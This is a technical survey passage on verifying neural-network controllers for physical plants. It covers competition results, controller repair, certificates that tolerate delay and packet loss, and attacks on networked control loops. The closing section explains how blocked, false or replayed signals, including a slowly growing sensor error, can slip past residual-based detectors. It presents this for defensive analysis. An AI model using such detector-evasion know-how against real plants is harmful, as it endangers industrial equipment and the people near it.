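In the navigation task, a small robot has to pass an obstacle and reach a goal. It was tested with two controllers of the same size, an ordinary one trained on individual states and a robust one trained on small sets of states, which took account of the worst command anywhere in each set. CORA proved the ordinary controller safe in 412 seconds and the robust one in 2.3 seconds. CROWN-Reach needed 640 pieces for the ordinary controller and 25 for the robust one.

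The likely reason is that robust training makes a network's output vary less across a set of similar states, which keeps the enclosure small. This makes the problem easier to solve in training than in the verification tool. The competition report doesn't compare how well the two controllers drive, so it is unknown whether robust training makes the controller drive worse.

Nobody solved the docking task. A spacecraft approaches another one and must stay below a speed limit that gets stricter as the two get closer:

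speed ≤ 0.2 + 0.002054 × distance

The speed is in metres per second and the distance in metres. The plant's equations are linear, and simulated runs look safe. Sasaki and colleagues blame the curved speed limit, the only one of its kind in the competition.

The narrow margin probably contributes too. In the closest and fastest starting state, the spacecraft is 99 metres away and moves at 0.396 metres per second, while the limit is 0.403. An enclosure 0.007 metres per second too large would spoil the proof. JuliaReach completed the proof after the range of starting velocities was halved, which lowered the highest starting speed to 0.198 metres per second.

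### One pendulum, two ways to update the command

The single pendulum is the most useful result for anyone who controls a plant over a network, because the verdict depends entirely on timing. A motor at the pivot has to bring a tilted rod closer to upright. If θ is the angle from upright and u is the network's command, then

θ″ = 2·sin θ + 8u

The rod starts at an angle of 1 to 1.175 radians (57 to 67 degrees) and may already be falling at up to 0.2 radians per second. From 0.5 to 1 second after the start, the angle must stay between 0 and 1 radian.

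CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved this for sample-and-hold control with an update every 0.05 seconds. The same network fails with continuous updates. Sasaki and colleagues report that when immrax simulated a run from the largest starting angle and speed, the rod was still outside the permitted range after 0.5 seconds. *ARCH-COMP25 AINNCS* (Manzanas Lopez, 2025) had already reported this disagreement and traced it to the different assumptions about updates.

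The controller does better with older information, probably because the network pushes hard while the rod is far from upright and eases off once the rod starts to swing back. With continuous updates it eases off immediately, but with sample-and-hold each strong push lasts until the next update, so the rod swings back slightly faster and gets inside the limit just in time. In a task that penalized overshoot more heavily, the same lag could have caused a failure, as delay did in the one-state loop.

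In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) tested a new tool, CLIPPER, on the competition's tasks. They replaced each plant's continuous motion with forward Euler steps, which assume constant velocity during each step. The pendulum network also breaks its requirement in this version of the task.

To see why, suppose for simplicity that the rod starts in the worst state and accelerates towards upright at a constant 2.2 radians per second squared. After 0.5 seconds it reaches an angle of exactly 1 radian. Ten Euler steps with the same acceleration put it at 1.0275, because each step uses the velocity from the start of the step and ignores the speed the rod gains during it.

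The approximation causes more serious errors in another competition task, a cart on a spring. With 0.5-second steps, forward Euler roughly triples the size of the cart's free oscillation in ten steps, although the real oscillation would stay the same size. All four competition tools proved that two controllers for this cart met their requirement, but both controllers failed it in the Euler version.

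Forward Euler is a poor approximation at these step sizes, so its failures are not evidence that the controllers are bad. The difference between sample-and-hold and continuous updates matters more, because real controllers hold their commands. The pendulum proofs depend on an update exactly every 0.05 seconds. If a late packet made the network hold one command for 0.08 seconds, neither the proofs nor immrax's counterexample would apply.

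immrax's proofs for cruise control, the cart and navigation need the same caution. They are valid for a controller that updates continuously, and an engineer who planned to run it ten times a second would need one of the other tools.

### What the proofs leave out

The networks in the competition are small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers each, according to Sasaki and colleagues. The pendulum's network has two layers of 25 neurons and about 750 parameters, almost the same as the one that balanced the pendulum in the Simplex experiment. The robot policies that turn camera images into movements have billions of parameters.

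The plant's equations can be an obstacle as well as the size of the network. CLIPPER can split either the range of a state variable or the range of a neuron's input, and it chooses the split expected to give the larger improvement. On the competition's tasks, it never split a neuron's input. Akinwande and colleagues conclude that most of the error came from enclosing the plant's equations. In a network with 500 neurons that steers a simple car, only seven neurons could not be determined to be on or off.

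CLIPPER also splits sets during a run, while most tools split only the starting set. With the same number of pieces, this made the final enclosure 1.4 to 1.7 times tighter in two tests. CLIPPER still could not solve the quadrotor or docking tasks, and neither could the five other tools that Akinwande and colleagues ran on the Euler versions. One of those tools, CORA, had verified the quadrotor in continuous time.

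Long runs with frequent updates are also difficult. In one task, a cart balances a pole for ten seconds with an update every 0.02 seconds, so a tool must enclose the commands and states 500 times. CORA completed a proof only with the starting range of each of the four variables cut to 40% of its original width, which left about 2.6% of the original set by volume.

Camera images are harder still, because a tool needs a formula for the images the camera produces. Akinwande and colleagues tested an emergency braking system using a neural network to generate the image for each distance. Their image experiments took 120 hours of computing on a powerful graphics processor, even though the plant had only two state variables. A proof of this kind covers only the generated images, which may differ from those of a real camera in the rain.

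The plant models are also exact. The pendulum's mass is fixed at 0.5, its pivot has no friction and the network receives the true angle. Only the simple car includes an unknown disturbance, which changes its acceleration by at most 0.0001. Reachability analysis does not require these idealizations. A tool can treat the mass as a range, as it does the starting angle, but the enclosure then grows faster and more tasks end in "unknown".

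None of the tasks includes lost packets or varying delays. A constant delay would be fairly easy to add, since the tool could treat commands on their way to the plant as extra state variables. Packet loss is harder because each command either arrives or gets lost, which gives more than a million possible patterns over the pendulum's 20 control periods. A tool could merge the sets for all patterns after each period, but this would make the enclosure looser. Proofs based on Lyapunov or barrier functions avoid following every pattern, because they need a condition on each step instead of a calculation of the whole run.

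### Repairing a controller after a failed proof

When a controller fails verification, blocking the command that leads to an unsafe state is often too late. In the Simplex example, no controller could bring the one-state plant back from beyond 5. If only states above 6 are unsafe, a plant at 5.2 is still safe, but the mistake has already happened and the plant will pass 6 within nine periods. Retraining the network might remove the mistake, but it can also change the controller's behaviour everywhere and create new failures.

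*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, November 2026) presents an alternative called ReachECO. It works on learned controllers that divide the plant's states into many small cells and give one fixed command in each. The controllers in the experiments are built from lookup tables instead of ordinary neurons. A tool can read off the exact command for each cell, so it only has to enclose the plant's motion.

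ReachECO calculates the reachable set forwards until some part of it could enter an unsafe state on the next step. It then looks for a different command in that cell that avoids the unsafe state. If there isn't one, it goes back one period and looks for a command that leads to two safe steps, then goes back another period and looks for three, and so on. It records states from which no available command can prevent a later violation, so it doesn't search them again.

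The changes must be compatible, because a cell can have only one command and two repairs may need different ones. A solver looks for a combination that satisfies all the repairs while staying close to the original controller. ReachECO then resumes the forward calculation from the earliest period that the changes affect. When it finishes, it either returns a controller with a proof of safety or reports "unknown". Kresse and colleagues proved that it always finishes if the numbers of cells, commands and periods are finite.

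ReachECO was tested on a cruise control task simpler than the competition's because the car in front keeps a constant speed. It repaired all five controllers and proved them safe for unlimited time, because the reachable set eventually stopped growing. When given the states that no controller could keep safe, it changed about 8% of the controller's responses. With the same information, a method that retrained the same type of controller on its failures also led to a proof of safety, but changed 97% of the responses. The controllers' average reward rose after the repair, so making them safe did not reduce their performance on this task.

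In a robot navigation task, 1,000 simulated runs were all safe, but the computed reachable set included an unsafe state after three steps. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the proof then succeeded. Kresse and colleagues don't know whether those cells contained a rare real failure or whether the computed set was just too large. In either case, the change has little effect on the robot's behavior because it almost never visits those cells.

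They also proved three spacecraft docking controllers safe, after repairs where needed. The proofs covered a larger starting set than the competition's and followed the spacecraft to the docking point, more than 850 control periods later. One controller needed no changes. Another had been safe in only 76% of simulated runs from that starting set. It needed changes to 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of the total, and just over an hour of computing.

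These proofs apply to Kresse and colleagues' own controllers, not to the network in the competition's docking task, which is still unverified. The result suggests that an engineer who needs a proof should, before training a controller, choose a type that is easy to verify.

The method has been tested only on plants with few state variables, and the search requires a lot of computation when a mistake happens many control periods before the violation. The method also assumes that each command takes effect on time and lasts for exactly one period. If a packet arrives late, the plant can enter a repaired cell while the command from the previous cell is still in force.

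## Proofs that allow for delay, irregular sampling and lost packets

Proofs based on Lyapunov or barrier functions only require a condition to hold over a single step, so they can allow for late and lost packets without tracing every possible pattern of delays and losses. Researchers first developed these proofs for neural network controllers in an ideal loop, where measurements arrive instantly, and later extended them to cover network faults.

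### Training a controller and its Lyapunov function together

A Lyapunov function V is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. The loop is stable if V falls by at least a fixed proportion in every control period:

V(x(k+1)) ≤ r·V(x(k)), with r below 1

After k periods, V is at most r^k times its starting value, so the state must approach the target. In continuous time the condition is dV/dt ≤ −ε·V, and V then shrinks at least as fast as e^(−εt).

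Suppose a neural network controls the plant x(k+1) = 1.2·x(k) + u(k), with commands limited to ±1, and has learned the rule u = −x within those limits. Let V = x². From x = 1 the state moves to 0.2, so V falls by 96%. From 4.9 the state moves only to 4.88, so V falls by 0.8%, and from 5 V doesn't fall at all. The proof therefore covers starting states up to 4.9 from the target, a set called a region of attraction. It also proves safety if this region lies entirely inside the safe set.

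Plants with many state variables need a more complicated V, which a second neural network can represent. A training algorithm searches for counterexamples, states where V does not decrease, and adjusts both networks until it finds no more. Because the search could have missed some, a verifier must then prove a bound on the change in V across the whole region.

Mobility Engineering Technology's *Creating and Verifying Stable AI-Controlled Systems in a Rigorous, Flexible Way* describes how researchers at MIT and elsewhere made this practical for more complex systems. During training, they found counterexamples with methods that need little computation. For the rigorous check, they used α,β-CROWN, a program that computes guaranteed limits on a neural network's output. They applied the method to a simulated pendulum, a path-tracking vehicle and a drone that hovered in two dimensions using laser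 distance sensors. They left gusts of wind and other disturbances to future work.

### Putting the guaranteed limits into the training

Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, calculate guaranteed limits during training, so the algorithm can reduce them directly. They also prove something different. Instead of the distance to one target, they consider the distance d between any two runs of the plant, and require

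d(t) ≤ e^(−ct)·d(0)

A plant with this property is called contracting. If one run is a drone's planned flight and the other is its real flight, the real flight converges toward the plan. For a certain class of plants, the tracking command is π(x) − π(x′) + u′, where π is the neural network, x is the actual state, and x′ and u′ are the planned state and command.

A second neural network learns how to measure the distance. It produces a matrix M for each state, and the plant is contracting if

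M·J + Jᵀ·M + dM/dt + 2c·M

has no positive eigenvalue anywhere in the region. J describes how the plant's motion, including the controller's response, changes with the state.

M appears several times in this expression, and a tool that treats each appearance as unrelated gets too wide a range, as the careless enclosure of x and u did in the previous section. Harapanahalli and colleagues rearranged the expression to reduce the problem. In their one-variable example, the original form gives a range from −5.75 to 1.5, which proves nothing, while the rearranged form gives −5 to 0, which is enough for the proof. They also cut the number of extreme cases to check from 2^(n²) to 2^n for n state variables, or from more than 10³⁰ to 1,024 for a drone with ten. Training the controller and the distance measure for this drone took less than ten minutes, not counting compilation.

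The guarantee applies only while both runs stay inside the verified region, and contraction alone does not keep them there. It also assumes the command follows the state continuously and without delay. Like the immrax proofs in the competition, it therefore doesn't cover sample-and-hold control.

### Counting what is still on its way

A single old measurement can spoil a Lyapunov proof even if the loop is stable. With one period of delay and a gain of 0.5, the one-state loop is

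x(k+1) = 1.2·x(k) − 0.5·x(k−1)

This loop is well within the stable range, but x² can still rise. If the state is 0 now and was 1 one period ago, the next state is −0.5, so x² rises from 0 to 0.25. Any other Lyapunov function of the current state alone would also rise, because its minimum is at x = 0. The function therefore also has to include the old measurement that is about to affect the plant.

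Montazeri and Siami (2025), in *Delay-Independent Safe Control with Neural Networks*, do this for plants of the form

dx/dt = A₀·x(t) + A₁·x(t−τ) + B·Φ(C·x(t−τ))

where Φ is the neural network, τ is the delay and the matrices describe the plant. They first enclose the network between two straight lines, so that γ₁·y ≤ Φ(y) ≤ γ₂·y for every measurement y in a certain range. The loop then has to meet two conditions:

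- A₀ has no negative entries off its diagonal, and B, C and A₁ + B·γ₁·C have no negative entries at all. States that start at zero or above then stay there.
- The matrix A₀ + A₁ + B·γ₂·C describes a stable plant.

If both hold, the loop is stable for a constant delay of any length. The proof uses a weighted sum of the state variables plus whatever is still passing through the delay, much like counting the water in a set of tanks and in the pipes between them. If this total keeps falling, the length of the delay doesn't affect stability, although a longer delay slows the guaranteed rate of decay.

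The paper's example has three state variables and is unstable without control, because each variable reinforces all three with a strength of 3 after the delay. The neural network, which learned from a PID controller, counteracts this with a strength between 2.44 and 3. The remaining delayed influence is at most 0.56, which is small enough for the rest of the plant's dynamics to keep the system stable. Simulations with delays from 0.2 to 16 seconds agreed with the proof.

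The conditions also cover uncertain parameters, because an engineer can use the lowest possible values in the first condition and the highest in the second. If the entries of A₀ and A₁ in the example can be up to 0.5 higher than expected, the loop still passes, but the slowest decay rate in the second condition falls from 3.32 to 0.32 per second, which removes about 90% of the margin.

The test takes less than a tenth of a millisecond. An established method that Montazeri and Siami adapted for comparison took 2.22 seconds in one configuration and could not certify the loop in another.

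This result holds for every delay, but only for a narrow class of plants. The two conditions together imply that A₀, the part of the plant that responds immediately, is stable on its own. In the example, the instability comes only through A₁, which has the same delay as the controller, so the destabilizing effect and its correction arrive together. If the network were the only source of delay, A₁ would be zero. For a plant with one measurement and one command, the first condition would then rule out any command that opposes the deviation. The result therefore doesn't cover an ordinary unstable plant at the far end of a slow link, and it doesn't contradict the earlier one-state example, which no gain could stabilize with five periods of delay.

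### Measurements at irregular times

*Aperiodic-sampled neural network controllers with closed-loop stability verifications (extended version)* (Ma, Hu and colleagues, 2025) covers event-triggered control, where the sensor sends a measurement only when the state has changed enough. The neural network computes a command from each measurement that arrives, and the actuator holds that command until the next one.

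The sensor decides by comparing the change since its last message with the distance from the target. Leaving out the weights on the different state variables, it calculates

m = ε₁·|x − x*|² + ε₂·|x_sent − x*|² − |x − x_sent|²

where x* is the target and x_sent is the last state it sent. Suppose the target is 0, the sensor last sent 1, and ε₁ and ε₂ are both 0.1. When the state reaches 0.7, m is 0.06, so the old measurement is still good enough. At 0.34, m is −0.32, and a simple trigger would send a new one.

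The trigger that Ma and colleagues use also keeps a running reserve, which grows while m is positive and shrinks while m is negative. The sensor sends only when the reserve plus a multiple of m falls below zero, so if m turns negative briefly after a long positive period, the sensor sends nothing. In a second version, the system calculates at each transmission when to send next. It doesn't have to monitor the state between transmissions, but it also doesn't detect disturbances during that time.

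The stability proof combines a Lyapunov function with extra terms for the time between messages, and bounds each neuron's response between straight lines. The plant is linear apart from an uncertain part, described by an integral quadratic constraint, which limits how strongly that part can respond to its input, added up over time. An optimisation then chooses the trigger's settings while making the proven region of attraction as large as possible. A more tolerant trigger sends fewer packets but would normally make this region smaller. The example is a numerical model of an inverted pendulum.

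In this proof, the trigger determines the gaps between measurements. The proof assumes that messages arrive instantly and are never lost. To allow for losses, it would need a limit on how long the sensor might have to keep retransmitting.

### Staying close to a reference

A plant model always leaves out some dynamics, such as those of a flexible joint or fuel sloshing in a tank. *Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems Through Keep-Close Approach* (Zenati and Aouf, 2026) examines how far the real loop can deviate from a reference model already known to be robust. It uses a linear approximation of the neural network to write equations for this deviation. A Lyapunov function and integral quadratic constraints then give worst-case limits on the deviation, even with unmodelled dynamics and time delays.

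They calculate two bounds, one on the relative squared deviation accumulated over a run and one on the largest squared deviation at any moment. The second is more useful for safety, because a small accumulated deviation could still include a brief, dangerous swing. If a reference robot arm always stays at least 3 degrees inside its limit and the squared deviation never exceeds 4 square degrees, the real arm stays at least 1 degree inside.

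Zenati and Aouf apply the method to a single-link robot arm and the Apollo lander. The method's weak point is probably its constraint on unmodelled effects. Engineers have to estimate how large these effects can be, and the guarantee fails if the estimate is too low.

### From expected growth to a probability

No finite limit on the state can be certain when packets get lost at random, because a long enough run of losses is always possible. Akbarzadeh and colleagues therefore calculate a probability. They use a barrier function B that is never negative, is at most η in every permitted starting state and at least β in every unsafe one. B may rise or fall from step to step, but its expected value may grow by no more than a constant c:

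E[B(next)] ≤ B(now) + c

The probability of reaching an unsafe state within T steps is then at most

(η + c·T)/β

To see why, add to B an allowance of c for every step that remains. At the start, the sum is at most η + c·T. In each step, B rises by at most c on average and the allowance falls by c, so the sum doesn't grow on average. When the system reaches an unsafe state, the sum is at least β. If this happened in more than a fraction (η + c·T)/β of runs, those runs alone would pull the average above η + c·T, which is impossible.

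Their example is an electrical circuit with random disturbances and a measurement delay of three steps, in which 7% of measurements and 10% of commands are lost. The values are η = 0.0228, β = 0.3131 and c = 0.0000763. For 100 steps, the sum starts at no more than 0.0304, so the probability of failure is at most 0.0304/0.3131, or 9.7%, and the circuit stays safe with a probability of at least 90%.

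Most of that 9.7% comes from the starting states, and the 100 steps add only 2.4 percentage points. But the bound grows with each further step and reaches 100% after about 3,800 steps, which is just over three minutes at 0.05 seconds a step.

The bound is conservative partly because it leaves out the controller's effect in moving the state towards the target. In the one-state plant with a = 1.2, K = 1.2 and 10% loss, the expected value of x² after one step is 0.144·x² + σ². A large deviation therefore usually shrinks quickly, but the bound includes only the growth of σ² per step.

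The delay limit has no such margin. In 20 simulated runs, the controller kept the circuit safe with a delay of three steps. With four, the circuit entered the unsafe region, even though its oscillations die away on their own if it is left undisturbed. Akbarzadeh and colleagues expected this because they had designed the controller for three steps, but it means that an extra 0.05 seconds of delay is enough to invalidate the guarantee.

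The proof also has two gaps. First, it requires a high value of B only where both the plant's state and the controller's estimate of it are unsafe. After a few lost packets, the plant could be unsafe while the estimate is still safe. *Safe Packetized Control for Stochastic Constrained Networked Systems* closes this gap by requiring a high value wherever the plant's current state is unsafe and its recent states were safe, which covers the moment the plant first becomes unsafe. Second, the 2025 calculation averages over lost measurements by using an estimate that is always 93% measurement and 7% prediction, whereas a real controller has either the whole measurement or none of it. The bound therefore leaves out some of the harm from losing several measurements in a row.

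### What a worse network costs

The packetised method uses the same probability bound, with a buffer of future commands at the actuator. Its developers also tested their academic example on a worse network:

| | Easier network | Harder network |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement delay | 2 steps | 3 steps |
| Commands lost | 3% | 7% |
| Commands per packet | 3 | 4 |
| Guaranteed safety over 200 steps | 93% | 92% |
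| Risk added per 1,000 steps | 2.2 points | 5.7 points |

The guarantee for 200 steps hardly changes, because most of the risk again comes from the starting states, but each further step adds 2.6 times as much risk. Over 10,000 steps, the bound on the probability of failure would be 28% on the easier network and 64% on the harder one. Two networks can therefore look nearly equal in a proof for a short run but differ a great deal over a working day.

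### Neural networks and bursts of losses

The 2025 controller multiplies the estimated state by a fixed matrix and the 2026 controller uses polynomials, so neither is a neural network. These forms make the proofs manageable because they turn the condition on B into matrix inequalities that standard software can solve.

For a neural network whose commands get lost with probability p, a verifier would have to show that

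p·B(after a lost command) + (1 − p)·B(after a new command) ≤ B(now) + c

on average over the disturbances, for every state and every possible content of the delay and the buffer. Tools like α,β-CROWN can bound expressions that contain a neural network, so this looks feasible for small plants. The number of variables is the main obstacle. The circuit has only two state variables, but its barrier function needs 30 numbers to keep track of old states, estimates and commands. A method that checks 2^n extreme cases, like the one for contraction, would need about a billion checks for 30 variables.

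Both proofs also assume that packet losses are independent, which can be dangerous when losses come in bursts. Take the one-state plant with a = 2, the gain that removes the whole deviation, and B = x². With 10% independent losses, the expected value of B after one step is 0.4 times its current value, plus the disturbance, so the loop easily meets the proofs' condition. On the bursty link described earlier, where a loss is followed by another half of the time, the factor just after a loss is 2, and the mean square grows without limit. A proof for such a link has to include the link's condition in the state.

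### Replacing a predictive controller by a neural network

Model predictive control has a well-developed theory of stability. Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, transfer its guarantees to a neural network that imitates it. They first design a predictive controller that tolerates any command error up to ε, and must then ensure that the neural network's command never differs from that controller's by more than ε.

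At the training points, they can simply measure the difference, which is at most ε_D. Between the points, they rely on limits to how quickly each controller's command changes with the state. If these limits are L_MPC for the predictive controller and L_NN for the neural network, and the nearest training point is a distance d away, then

difference ≤ ε_D + (L_MPC + L_NN)·d

Their main example is a simulated chemical reactor with four concentrations as its state. With ε = 0.05, ε_D = 0.01 and limits of 3.15 and 3.5, every state needs a training point within 0.04/6.65, or about 0.006, which took 6.4 million points. The predictive controller averages 20.73 milliseconds per command, so computing a command for every point would take about 37 hours on one processor thread.

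The neural network needed 0.59 milliseconds per command, compared with 20.73 for the predictive controller. In 16,000 commands from 100 simulated runs, its commands never differed from the predictive controller's by more than 0.0009, far below the permitted 0.05, and neither controller broke a limit. The speed makes little difference for this reactor, which needs a new command only every 30 seconds, but it could help with a faster plant or a very small computer.

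"Certified" somewhat overstates the result, because only the neural network's limit is proven. The training algorithm enforces that limit through the weights. The predictive controller's limit is the steepest change found at 10,000 sample points, and the change could be steeper between them. A predictive controller's behaviour can also change abruptly where one of its constraints takes effect. A training point across such a boundary from a given state doesn't count for that state, however close it is, and the spacing of the points doesn't guarantee one on the same side.

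Tolerance also reduces the operating range. In a second example, the predictive controller for a drone that moves up and down plans 30 steps ahead and has to allow for errors that grow over those steps. By the end of the plan, this allowance removes about 31% of the permitted range of heights and 37% of the range of speeds.

The proof includes neither network delay nor packet loss, but its allowance for command errors could cover some of both. If a packet is lost and the actuator holds the last command, the error is the difference between that command and the one the predictive controller would now choose. Near the set point, this error is probably well below 0.05, but during a start-up it might not be. To handle a longer, known delay properly, the state would have to include the commands in transit. For the reactor, even one extra variable would require more than a hundred times as many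 training points on the same kind of grid.

### Repairing a certificate after something has changed

A certificate applies only to the situations its designers anticipated. If someone leaves a pallet in a robot's path, the existing certificate doesn't cover it. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, repair the certificate around a new obstacle and leave the rest unchanged.

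They use a barrier certificate without probabilities. B is at most zero in every starting state, positive in every unsafe state, and satisfies

B(next) ≤ λ·B(now), with λ between 0 and 1

A state where B is zero or negative can therefore never lead to one where B is positive.

When a new obstacle appears, the method draws a box around it, typically about twice the obstacle's size. Outside the box, the old controller and certificate still apply. Inside, the method first adjusts only the last layer of the neural network that represents B, which is a quick linear optimisation. If that fails, it adjusts the controller as well, and if that also fails, it retrains both inside the box. Finally, it checks that the old and new certificates fit together wherever the plant can enter or leave the box.

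| Simulated task | Repair, first obstacle | Full retraining, first obstacle | Repair, third obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 68 s | 1,516 s | 14 s |
| B2 | 50 s | 1,310 s | 11 s |
| Mountain car | 322 s | 1,114 s | 29 s |
| Pendulum | 932 s | Failed | 86 s |

Later repairs are usually faster because they can start from an earlier one. Full retraining succeeded within its two-hour limit in only three cases, all of them first obstacles. Lv and colleagues report an average speed-up of 17.3 times over full retraining, based on those three cases, where the speed-up ranged from 3.5 to 26 times. After five obstacles, the repaired controllers earned 16.2% less reward than the original.

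The method was also compared with a shield, a safety filter that checks and corrects commands during every run. For B1 with three obstacles, the three repairs took 96 seconds in total, while the shield's checks and corrections took 573 seconds over 200 runs, 3% of which still failed. Neither time includes obstacle detection, which both methods require.

The robot still needs another safeguard during the repair. It can stop and wait for a minute, or for the 15 minutes that the first pendulum repair took, but a drone in flight can't. The method also covers only new unsafe regions. If the floor becomes slippery or the delay grows from three steps to four, the plant behaves differently, and even the parts of the certificate far from any obstacle may be wrong.

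### Checking the assumptions on a real network

Researchers have tried nearly all of these methods only in simulation. A simulated network has a constant delay because it is programmed that way, and its losses are independent because a random number generator produces them. Simulations can therefore reveal mistakes in the mathematics, but they can't show whether a real link meets the proof's assumptions. On the Simplex pendulum, a physical system, the slowest round trip took almost the whole control period, even though the signals never left the chip.

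A hardware trial of a certified controller should record the delays and how long each burst of lost packets lasted, as well as whether the plant stayed safe. A few hundred safe runs on a lightly loaded network would provide little evidence about conditions that violate the proof's assumptions.

Engineers can also check the assumptions while the plant is running. If every command packet carries the time stamp of the measurement it is based on, a monitor can calculate how old the information is and count the packets that never arrived. For the circuit, if a command were based on a measurement four steps old, the guarantee would no longer hold, and a backup controller could take over. Both the monitor and the backup have to be beside the plant, because a remote controller can't hand over control when the link is broken.

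## Tampering with the signals in the loop

A time stamp shows how old a measurement is only if nobody has altered the stamp. Most of the faults described so far are accidental, such as randomly lost packets and stuck thermometers. An attacker can choose the most harmful fault, trigger it at the worst moment and make the signals look normal, so a controller that copes with years of random faults may still fail against a deliberate one.

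### Blocked, false and replayed signals

An attacker with access to the network can interfere with measurements, commands or both:

- Blocked signals never arrive.
- False data arrive on time but contain the wrong values.
- Replayed data are genuine signals from an earlier time, which the attacker sends again in place of the current ones.

Blocking resembles random packet loss, except that the attacker chooses which packets to drop. An attacker who blocks 10% of a day's packets can block them consecutively. The plant with a = 1.2 then gets no commands for 2.4 hours, while its deviation doubles every 0.4 seconds. The average loss rate is the same as with 10% random losses, so a guarantee based on that rate does not protect against this attack. Blocking is easy to notice, though, if the loop transmits every period, and a backup controller beside the plant can then take over.

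False data are harder to notice because no packet is missing. Replayed data can look even more convincing, since a recording of steady operation contains the noise and small fluctuations of a real plant. The controller then responds to the recording, and the plant runs without feedback.

Cryptography helps against both forged and replayed messages. A code attached to each message can show who sent it, and a counter can show that it is new. But an intruder who controls the sensor's computer can attach valid codes to false values.

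### A sensor error that looks smaller than it is

Suppose the plant x(k+1) = 1.2·x(k) + u(k) has a controller with gain K = 0.7, and an attacker adds a constant b to every measurement. The command is then −0.7·(x + b), and the loop becomes

x(k+1) = 0.5·x(k) − 0.7·b

The state settles where both sides are equal, at x = −1.4·b. The reading is x + b, so it settles at −0.4·b. If b is 1 and the safe set ends at a deviation of 1, the plant settles outside the safe set while the reading is well inside it. The reading is even more misleading early on, because two periods after the tampering begins, the plant is at −1.05 and the reading is −0.05.

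Safeguards that use the same reading fail too. With b = 2.5, the plant settles at −3.5 and the reading at −1. The Simplex monitor for this plant has to switch to the backup controller by the time the deviation reaches 3.33, but it would not switch because the reading is only −1.

The size of the effect depends on the gain. With K = 1.2, the plant settles at −1.2·b and the reading at −0.2·b. With K = 0.37, the gain that tolerated two periods of delay, they settle at about −2.2·b and −1.2·b. The lower gain tolerates more delay, but the same false reading pushes the plant almost twice as far. Its only advantage against this tampering is that the reading also settles farther from zero, which makes the problem easier to detect.

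With a PID controller, a constant sensor error b doesn't show in the reading once the plant settles. The controller's accumulated sum keeps changing the command until the reading equals the target, so if the target is zero, the plant settles at −b. If an attacker made the heated tank's thermometer read 16 °C too low, the operator's screen would show the target of 60 °C while the liquid was at 76 °C and starting to break down. The separate protection system would shut off the steam at 75 °C, provided its own thermometer was still accurate.

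### Checking measurements against a prediction

The usual detector uses a model of the plant to predict the next measurement. Here the prediction is 1.2 times the last reading plus the last command. The detector subtracts it from the new reading and raises an alarm if the difference, called the residual, is too large. Ordinary disturbances and noise always cause some residual. False errors b(k) add

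b(k+1) − 1.2·b(k)

A disturbance of exactly this size would have produced the same readings without any tampering, so the detector can only test whether such a disturbance is plausible. The table compares two kinds of tampering to a real disturbance, leaving out ordinary noise.

| What happens | Residual | Final reading | True state |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sensor error is a constant 1 | 1 at first, then −0.2 | −0.4 | −1.4 |
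| A real disturbance pushes the plant by −0.2 every period | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| The sensor error starts at 0.1 and grows by 20% per period | 0.1 at first, then 0 | 0 | −3.8 after 20 periods, and still growing |

After the first moment, the readings look the same under the constant error as under the real disturbance, although the plant is 3.5 times as far from its target. A detector could catch the initial jump, but an attacker can avoid the jump by introducing the error gradually.

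The alarm threshold is a compromise between false alarms and slow detection. If ordinary residuals have a standard deviation of 0.1 and there are ten readings a second, a threshold of 0.3 causes about 2,300 false alarms a day, which operators would soon ignore. A threshold of 0.5 causes about one every two days. But if the attacker introduces the constant error of 1 gradually, a detector with the higher threshold takes over a minute on average to raise an alarm, and the plant will have been at −1.4 for most of that time.

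Averaging many residuals makes the detector more sensitive. Over 100 readings, independent noise averages out to about 0.01, so a sensor error of 0.25 stands out clearly after ten seconds. A small steady disturbance or a slightly wrong model stands out too, so someone has to find out which of the three is the cause.

No threshold catches the growing error, because the error follows the plant's own equation. It grows without limit in an unstable plant, but would fade away in a plant that settles by itself, such as the heated tank. Sargolzaei, in *A Lyapunov-based Control Design for Centralized Networked Control Systems*, argues that false data can be treated as limited in size because the attacker wants to remain undetected. This example shows that the argument can fail for an unstable plant.

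Sargolzaei also compares model-based detectors with those that learn from data. Model-based detectors need little computing and suit real-time use, but they depend on an accurate model. Learned detectors handle complicated plants and uncertainty better, but they need more computing and make stability harder to analyse. Learned detectors can't solve the problem in the table, because two situations with identical readings give a neural network identical inputs.

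A second sensor with its own route to the detector would immediately show the difference between −0.4 and −1.4. To detect replayed data, the controller can add small random changes to its commands and check that the measurements respond, since recorded measurements won't. This method, called watermarking, disturbs the plant slightly and fails if the attacker can read the commands and calculate a convincing response.

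### A neural network that estimates the false data

A controller can also try to keep working during an attack. Lezhong Xu, Yupeng Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Control for Cyber–Physical Systems Under False Data Injection Attacks*, designed one for an attacker who alters the commands on their way to the actuator. The plant is

x(k+1) = A·x(k) + B·(u(k) + u_a(k))

Here u is the command that the controller sends, and u_a is the false part that the attacker adds. A neural network with ten neurons in its only hidden layer produces an estimate û_a, and the controller subtracts it from its ordinary command:

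u(k) = −K·x(k) − û_a(k)

If the estimate is right, the false part cancels out. To train the network, the controller also runs an attack-free model of the plant from the same starting state. Any difference between the plant and this model means the estimate is wrong. After every step, the training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to reduce the square of that difference.

The corrected command then goes through a safety filter. With h as its barrier function, the filter requires

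predicted h(next) ≥ (1 − γ)·h(now) + margin

The prediction includes the estimated attack, and the margin allows for errors in the estimate. In the simulation, γ was 0.9 and the margin was 0.4.

The simulated plant was a drone with five state variables and a control period of 0.01 seconds. The safe set restricted two of the variables to a circle of radius 3. The false command was a constant 4 plus two sine terms that depended on the drone's state, so it varied between 0 and 8. Under the ordinary controller, the drone left the safe set and never reached the target. With a safety filter but no correction for the attack, it stayed in the safe set but still missed the target. The full design kept the drone in the safe set and brought it to the target, as the network's estimate gradually approached the true attack.

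Lezhong Xu and colleagues also proved that the state eventually stays within a limited distance of the target. The design relies on several assumptions:

- The controller receives the true state, so false sensor readings are outside its scope.
- The model of the plant is exact, and there are no other disturbances.
- The attack depends on the plant's state in a way that the neural network can approximate, and its size is limited.

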